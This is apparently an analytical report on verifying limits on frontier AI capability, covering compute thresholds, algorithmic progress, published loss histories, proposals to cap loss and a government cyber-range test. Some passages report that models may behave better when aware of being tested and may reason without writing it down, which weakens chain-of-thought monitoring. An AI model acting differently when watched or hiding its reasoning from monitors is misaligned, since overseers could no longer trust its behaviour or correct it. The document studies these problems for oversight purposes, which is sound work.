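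METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a more extreme example. Lewis quotes 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. That update added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 to get from one minute to 293.

The choice of scale affects some kinds of limit more than others. A safety margin of 10 ECI points may cover a small difference in ability at one level and a large one at another, and a straight-line forecast works only on a scale where the trend is straight. A rule that a model must not outperform a named older model needs only a ranking of models. Zhang and colleagues' percentiles also stay the same if the scale is stretched, since 98% of models remain below the boundary. But their curve needs a formula to fill the gaps between models,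 and beyond the largest model it depends entirely on that formula. Lewis recommends arguing about specific outcomes wherever possible. For a verifier, that would mean limiting, for example, the share of a fixed set of hardened networks that a model can break into, which is meaningful without a general scale.

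## How quickly a compute figure goes out of date

Outsiders can check training compute more easily than any other part of the record, and several laws already use it to decide which models need extra scrutiny. But a threshold in FLOP stays the same while training methods improve, so developers can reach the same ability with less compute. A verifier therefore needs to know when a developer trained a model to judge what its compute total implies.

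### The thresholds in law

When a model passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer must notify the European Commission. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law's approach is to let companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the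 Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. More compute tends to bring more ability, and so more potential for harm. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and an outsider can check it. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Once a model is picked out, they would rely on other evidence such as tests, because they don't think compute should determine which precautions it needs.

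Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the 6ND rule, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much.

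Hooker proposes thresholds that adjust as the field changes, for example by covering a fixed percentage of each year's models. This would keep the rule aimed at leading developers, but it could work worse than a fixed threshold for a verifier concerned with one particular danger. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to be dangerous in 2026, an equally dangerous one may need far less in 2028, while a threshold based on the year's largest models would probably have risen.

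### How fast the required compute falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023, each giving a model's loss on one of a few standard collections of text. They fitted a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues', but let each year's better methods act like extra parameters and training data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This is a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

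In December 2025, Ho and colleagues made a new estimate from the ability scores behind the ECI. They assumed that

A = k ln C + b,

where A is ability, C is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. Their comparison of Llama models, in which ten times the compute added 0.39 units of ability on average, gives k = 0.168. They then worked out b for other models and found that, among the most capable ones, it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

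e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The uncertainty is very large, mostly because k is hard to estimate. The Llama 2 models give a fourfold fall each year, and the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their range, which also allows for uncertainty in the trend, runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when they looked at the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable models.

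The later estimate may be higher than the 2024 one partly because it is based on benchmark scores, which include gains from post-training and longer reasoning. The 2024 estimate is based on loss on a collection of text, which leaves those gains out.

The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
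|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | never |
| 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

At the central rate of six, a model trained two years from now with compute well below the EU's threshold would match one that just reaches California's threshold today.

A verifier who wants an upper bound should use a fast rate of progress instead of the central estimate. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with compute held fixed, better methods add 0.1 to 0.5 units of ability a year, or about 2 to 12 ECI points. If the verifier has thoroughly tested a two-year-old model and wants a ceiling for a new one with the same compute, they would have to allow for a gain of about 24 points at the fast end, more than three times the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That ceiling is for general ability and may be too low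 for mathematics, where the capability boundaries that Zhang and colleagues fitted rose much faster than in most other areas.

### Gains that depend on scale

All the rates in the table assume that better methods help small and large runs equally. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that required compute might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed well-known improvements from small models to measure how much each contributed, and these explained a gain of less than 10 times. Improvements they knew only from other papers added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

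They then compared how the transformer and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, improve with compute. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage went from small to very large as runs got bigger. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of about 6,900 times, most of it from the switch to the transformer. They also estimate that switching from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 method of dividing compute to Hoffmann and colleagues' method saves more at larger scales.

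As a hypothetical example of how quickly such an advantage grows, suppose an old and a new method do equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and above that point the new method's loss falls with an exponent 10% larger. To match the new method at 10²⁰ FLOP, the old one would need 100^0.1, or about 1.6, times as much compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it would need (10⁸)^0.1, or about 6.3, times as much.

If most progress is of this kind, the sixfold rate overstates how quickly people with little compute catch up. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that leading developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers' gains have been closer to those from hardware. Secrecy could widen this gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may be able to keep its improvements from spreading to the rest of the industry.

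This gives some support to limits on compute, since a developer restricted to small runs could not fully use the best methods or easily discover new ones. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to use more and more compute. Under a strict limit, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, and the past record is weak evidence of how many they would find.

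### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of a leading company's compute. As already mentioned, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP, and these include some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many took considerably less and that people outside the company often overestimate these totals. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure.

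Outside estimates had been high. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, a forum writer who publishes detailed compute estimates, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models. Replying to backslashN's post about the disclosure, Nesov lowered the estimate of the hardware behind them from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000.

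Kaplan also predicted that, as AI makes research more productive, a company might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it placed no limit on the speed of its research. If so, a threshold at that level could eventually exclude every model it was meant to cover. 机器之心 reports that New York's law uses the same figure as California's, and that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵.

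If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for only about 15 months of progress. Legislators would then have to lower it again, and each time it would cover more small developers and more harmless models. Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ would impose costs on smaller companies and help the richest laboratories. Those costs are real, but their size depends on what the law requires of developers who cross the threshold. A short notification would be much easier to justify than a full safety assessment.

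Compute still matters to Anthropic. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

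On the chip used in earlier examples, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, less than 2% of the quarter's spending. A company can therefore increase its compute greatly while each training run stays below the threshold, and some of the extra compute goes into finding methods that reduce the compute needed for the next run. A verifier who asks only for the final run's total compute will miss this.

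### Agreements that rely on compute

backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. If dangerous models need less compute than the proposal assumed, smaller clusters that nobody is watching could train them. Another forum user concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had modelled, so that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

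This is a serious objection. With the same chip as before, finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months takes about 16,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the equivalent run would need only 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 440 chips over the same six months. A covert group would also avoid much of the cost of research if the agreement required everybody to publish their methods.

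Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of the models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more compute. Those would include the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5. The relevant figure for an agreement is the compute at which the more dangerous abilities appear. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. Both inputs are Nesov's guesses, but Nesov reads Anthropic's statement correctly.

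By Nesov's figures, inspectors monitoring clusters large enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would catch an attempt to copy Fable 5 today. If methods kept improving at the same rate, smaller clusters would soon be enough, although gains that depend on scale would give inspectors more time. An agreement of this kind would need to lower its monitoring threshold on a schedule or stop the publication of methods that make small clusters useful.

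A total in FLOP also doesn't determine how much hardware a run needs. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones. According to Nesov, older Nvidia chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. Two runs of 10²⁶ operations could therefore take very different amounts of time on the same cluster. Nesov could not tell which format Anthropic's figure referred to, so an agreement would have to specify it.

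### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The calculations so far assume steady progress, but a single model can break the trend. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Until early 2026 its best scores rose along a nearly straight line. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview landed well above it. Anthropic estimated the speed-up by fitting one line up to a chosen model and another from that model onwards:

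| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Moving the break by one model more than doubles the estimated speed-up. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a 1-point error in either score changes the yearly rate between them by about 6 points.

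Later models fit the smaller estimate better. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, and a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as reporting that it scored only about 1 point above the old trend. According to figures given by 机器之心, Anthropic's scores rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 186.3 for an unreleased model in November, or about 39 points a year. That is much faster than before Mythos Preview, but well below 67 points a year.

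Breaks in a trend are hard to identify even with more data. Ho and colleagues simulated capability scores with no acceleration, and their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real scores, it found a break around April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar 90% acceleration at the same date. Epoch AI later compared trend lines and found that several accelerating curves predicted new scores about equally well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

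The cause of the jump matters to a verifier as much as its size. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, and kept the details secret. If Mythos Preview was mainly a much larger run, a verifier would have had reason to expect a stronger model from its compute total. If better methods were the main cause, a verifier using the previous year's relation between compute and ability would have set the upper bound on its ability too low. The December disclosure doesn't show which was the main cause, because Anthropic did not name the models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

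## Loss histories published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Loss should go out of date more slowly than total compute as a measure of a model's ability, because better pretraining methods lower loss just as larger runs do. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers loss a much better guide than total compute for this reason. Until late 2026, nobody outside the leading companies could check this on the strongest models.

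### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026, writing that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify showing competitors where the company stood. The history starts with GPT-3.5 and measures loss on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. In the table, the figures for the two oldest models are rounded and come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026), while those for later models come from 机器之心. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

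| Model | Year | Loss | Perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | – |

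OpenAI's loss barely changed for almost three years, except with GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. thezvi notes that even GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, and that loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. Progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 must therefore have come almost entirely from post-training and longer reasoning.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki says that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. Nothing in scaling theory makes this value special, and Pachocki adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The prediction gives a verifier a reason to prepare more tests, but it doesn't help in choosing them. Eliezer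 Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### The bend in early 2026

In METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

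The ratio depends heavily on where the series starts, because the earlier rate averages a sharp drop and a plateau. The first line falls by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, less than the 0.08 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the series started with GPT-4, the earlier rate would be close to zero and the ratio would be far higher. The rate after the break is more useful to a verifier than the ratio, though it is based on less than a year of releases.

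One possible cause is that AI systems now speed up pretraining research, in which case the faster fall might continue or steepen. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used computing power that was already available for them. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

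If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The unreleased model's loss is another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this doesn't rule out gw's account, which allows for several overlapping increases in scale. Compute figures for each model would help more. Raschka would like the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effects of larger runs and better methods.

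The bend could also come partly from the way OpenAI measured loss. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, according to thezvi, who doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Sampling noise alone is too small to explain the bend. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the sample contains only 100,000 independent tokens. The average is then uncertain by about

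2/√100,000 ≈ 0.006.

The fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.141, more than twenty times as large. (The difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3, on the other hand, may mean nothing.)

The choice of text is a more serious problem. OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent training focuses more on code, so part of the fall in loss may reflect a change in the training mix. Newer models have also been trained on newer programming libraries. If the sample uses those libraries, these models will predict it better even if they are no better at programming.

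In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of open models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. Results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly. That is some evidence against Ord's concern, but it comes from other companies' models and doesn't show whether OpenAI's bend would appear on web text. OpenAI could answer that question by publishing the same 13 models' losses on a second kind of text.

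OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have affected the flat part of the curve. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens. If it produced 1% fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, the reported loss would be about 0.009 too high, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such an error would hide some progress in 2024 but would not produce a fall in 2026.

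If OpenAI's loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it would drop from 0.732 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities to begin appearing, in two and a half months, and to 0.68, the other end of his range, in four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, this would take 17 to 28 months. A verifier who assumed the slower rate might have no tests ready if the faster one continued.

### Anthropic's history

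Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's losses since the first Claude model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measured loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. 机器之心 gives these figures, in which "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Model | Date | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
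| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
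| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third as large as OpenAI's. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. The tokenizer would have to produce about three times as many tokens to explain the whole difference, so the texts probably differ a lot too. Comparing slopes also requires care, because a fall of 0.01 is about 1% of OpenAI's loss and about 4% of Anthropic's.

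Techkoll reports that METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. From Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, loss fell by 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, a rate of 0.043 a year. The drop from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, was only about half as large.

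A verifier who saw only released models would therefore have missed about half of the fall in loss since April. An agreement covering only released models would also exclude the unreleased November model, which scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced about 14 points a year on its own index since September 2024. At that rate, the gap equals roughly six months of progress. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan confirmed the November model is the strongest Anthropic uses internally.

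### Equal losses, unequal abilities

The two histories contain several groups of models with almost the same loss and very different scores. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 span 22 points on Anthropic's index, although their losses differ by only 0.002. The three Claude Sonnet models span 10.5 points at a loss of 0.279. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

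Anthropic scored OpenAI's models itself, but Epoch AI's independent scores for o1 and o3 are within about 2 points of Anthropic's, and GPT-4.5 is still about 10 points below o3 on the public index. Anthropic's comparison is not perfectly fair for recent models, because it tested Claude at the best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public settings.

Kaplan attributes these gaps to large-scale reinforcement learning. The gaps make a low loss better evidence for a lower bound on capability than a high loss is for an upper bound. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the long reasoning training that produced o1, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. A developer with a better pretrained model can usually at least match the scores that weaker models reached with ordinary post-training. This is a bound on what the developer could achieve, so a particular finished model may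 score lower if its post-training was poor.

An upper bound would require a limit on how much later training can add at a fixed loss. Ivanov estimated the average gain from 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted

ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date),

after correcting the perplexities for differences between tokenizers. The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress did not depend on better pretraining.

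A verifier could use Ivanov's rate to update an old test result. If a model scored 150 two years ago and a new one has the same loss, the central estimate for the new model is about 164, and the upper end of the range gives 168. The new model could still exceed 168, because the range covers only uncertainty about the average trend, and a single model can lie well above that trend. Ivanov's sample also contains only reasoning models, so it excludes the largest jump in the two histories, from GPT-4o to o1. The score rose by 15.5 points at the same loss, more than two years of gains at Ivanov's rate. A verifier who had measured that rate before o1 appeared would have had no reason to expect this jump.

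Loss predicts scores much better within one company and over a short period. A straight line fitted to the seven Claude models in the table from Fable 5 onwards misses their scores by about 2 points on average. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, the line predicts a score of about 155, which is 15 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 25 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That loss is well outside the range of the fit, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the direction agrees with Ivanov's result. Newer models are more capable at the same loss, so a verifier who relied on older models would set the limit too low.

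Forecasts also depend on which older model a verifier starts from. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. If the same ratio holds from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the forecast is 178, close to the actual 176.4. Starting from o3 instead gives a much worse forecast of 199, even though o3 is arguably the better starting point because it had reasoning training like the newer model.

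### Why the index did not bend with the loss

Techkoll reports that METR finds no break in 2026 matching the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss, in either Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) or METR's own. If loss and ability moved together, both indices should have accelerated. The ECI trend did speed up in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, from 6 points a year to 14, but OpenAI's loss was flat at that time.

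On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation. They think models differ both in how well they predict a token and in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem. The indices let models write as many tokens as they need, so progress in the second ability can raise scores while loss stays flat. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

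Suppose, using invented numbers, that an index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, better prediction contributes 1 point and better use of output tokens contributes 13. In 2026, better prediction contributes 8 points and better use of output tokens contributes 6. The index rises in a straight line, but the loss curve bends sharply. The weakness of this explanation is that one source of progress has to slow down just as the other speeds up, by about the same amount. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from one to the other. METR presents the idea only as a possibility, in a note it describes as a less reviewed research update.

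Another possible reason is that points on the index do not represent equal steps in ability. If each point near the top of the scale takes a larger improvement, a real acceleration could look like a straight line. In that case, the loss curve would have shown an acceleration that the benchmarks did not. Better measures of how much each model's score depends on the length of its answers would help distinguish these explanations.

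### Proposals to limit loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would train past a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki expects existing auditing methods to get worse as loss falls, and models to become more aware that they are being tested.

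机器之心 summarises Pachocki's case for using loss. Loss condenses a broad range of abilities into one number, and it saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage, and a warning is more useful to a verifier before the model is finished.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, do not correspond to practical tests of danger, and do not reflect progress made after pretraining. The fourth difficulty is that nobody knows the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor on this text, so nobody can tell how much room for improvement is left. The fall from 0.761 to 0.732 removes 11% of the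 avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, but 26% if it is 0.65.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The equal-loss comparisons illustrate the first. Kaplan also argues that a developer can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, at almost no commercial cost. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a general capability index is harder to understate, since a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

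The remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan also compares four models that went through post-training together. An automated audit rated their misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better:

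| Model, from weakest to strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan concedes that this evidence is weak. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better only because it was being watched. OpenAI worries about the opposite, that better pretrained models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that this is happening to some extent, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

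If Kaplan is right about how developers would respond, a limit on loss would also weaken the evidence a verifier uses to infer ability from loss. The relation between loss and ability in past models reflects how companies divided their effort between pretraining and post-training. A company that could no longer improve its pretrained models would put more effort into post-training, and its models would be more capable than the old relation predicts from their loss. Ivanov calculates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress, but warns that the estimate may not apply once the cap changes developers' incentives.

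Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Most of these measures require testing a finished model, which brings back the problems that made training records attractive. Kaplan responds that the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed could examine unreleased models. Kaplan also supports waiting some days before using a new internal model for AI capabilities research, which would give the evaluators time to work.

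Larsen and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, support even a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies stop for at least a few months from training models with a lower perplexity. They think this is good but worse than other ways of slowing AI down. They are less worried than Pachocki about comparing companies, because a third party could prepare a shared dataset. They are more concerned that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

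They also point out that a cap on loss would not stop companies from discovering better pretraining methods. The unused methods would accumulate, and someone could steal them, or a company could apply them all at once when the cap ended. If gw's account of OpenAI's bend is right, OpenAI did something similar when it put two years of research into a single model. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on these methods as well. They still think a temporary delay is worthwhile, and that a common standard would be easier to improve than to create from nothing.

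### A test of foresight

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied a good test of whether anyone can predict a dangerous ability from loss. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. AISI consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the design, gave the network strong security controls, and did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. Experts spent five months building the range, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026).

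GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. With 11 successes out of 11, its true success rate is at least 76% at 95% confidence, so luck can't explain the change.

The result has limits as a measure of real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network, that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, and the newer models found attack paths that AISI had not built into it.

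机器之心's account gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra but no figure for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol. The closest available evidence is thezvi's remark that GPT-5.5 is similar to GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876. If GPT-5.6 Sol's loss was no higher than 0.876, the change from complete failure to complete success happened as loss fell by at most 0.115. This limit is rough because a later model number does not guarantee a lower loss.

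Exact figures would not have made a forecast much easier. Before the Astra models, a verifier would have had only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, which were equally consistent with a threshold just below its loss and with one that no model would reach for years. Post-training could also have caused much of the change, since hacking attacks are easy to score automatically. Without losses for all three models and details of their post-training, nobody can say how much of the change came from lower loss and how much from post-training.

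AISI had stated the clearest expectation, and it was wrong. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the cyber range to hold "for a lot longer". Nine days before the result, Pachocki published a prediction about losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but did not name any ability. GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the network at a loss of 0.761, before its loss had fallen that far.

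A verifier with access to OpenAI's records would still have had good reason to test the new models early. A fall of 0.115 is about four times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which came with a clear gain in general ability. The verifier could have expected a much stronger model and demanded access before release, but would have had to test the model on the range to discover that it could break into a hardened network.

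## Whether records can be trusted, and a worked bound

A forecast based on training records is reliable only if the records are genuine, meaning that they describe the run that produced the model, and complete, meaning that they leave out no other training. A developer under a capability limit has a motive to supply false or incomplete records. Baker and colleagues therefore have the verifier check the computing work that the developer declares and establish that the developer has not left any large amount undeclared.

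### Matching a record to a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, a way to check a developer's claims about how it trained a model. The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, containing the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier then tests whether training on that data would have produced those checkpoints.

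Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. It would also fail to match exactly, because random variation in the hardware means that no two runs end with identical parameters. The verifier instead re-runs samples. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the data declared for the next stretch, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint:

error = (distance between the two results) ÷ (average distance each moved from the starting checkpoint).

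If the parameters moved about 10 units in each version and the two results are 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.5/10, or 0.05. Repeating an honestly recorded stretch of training several times shows how much error the hardware alone causes.

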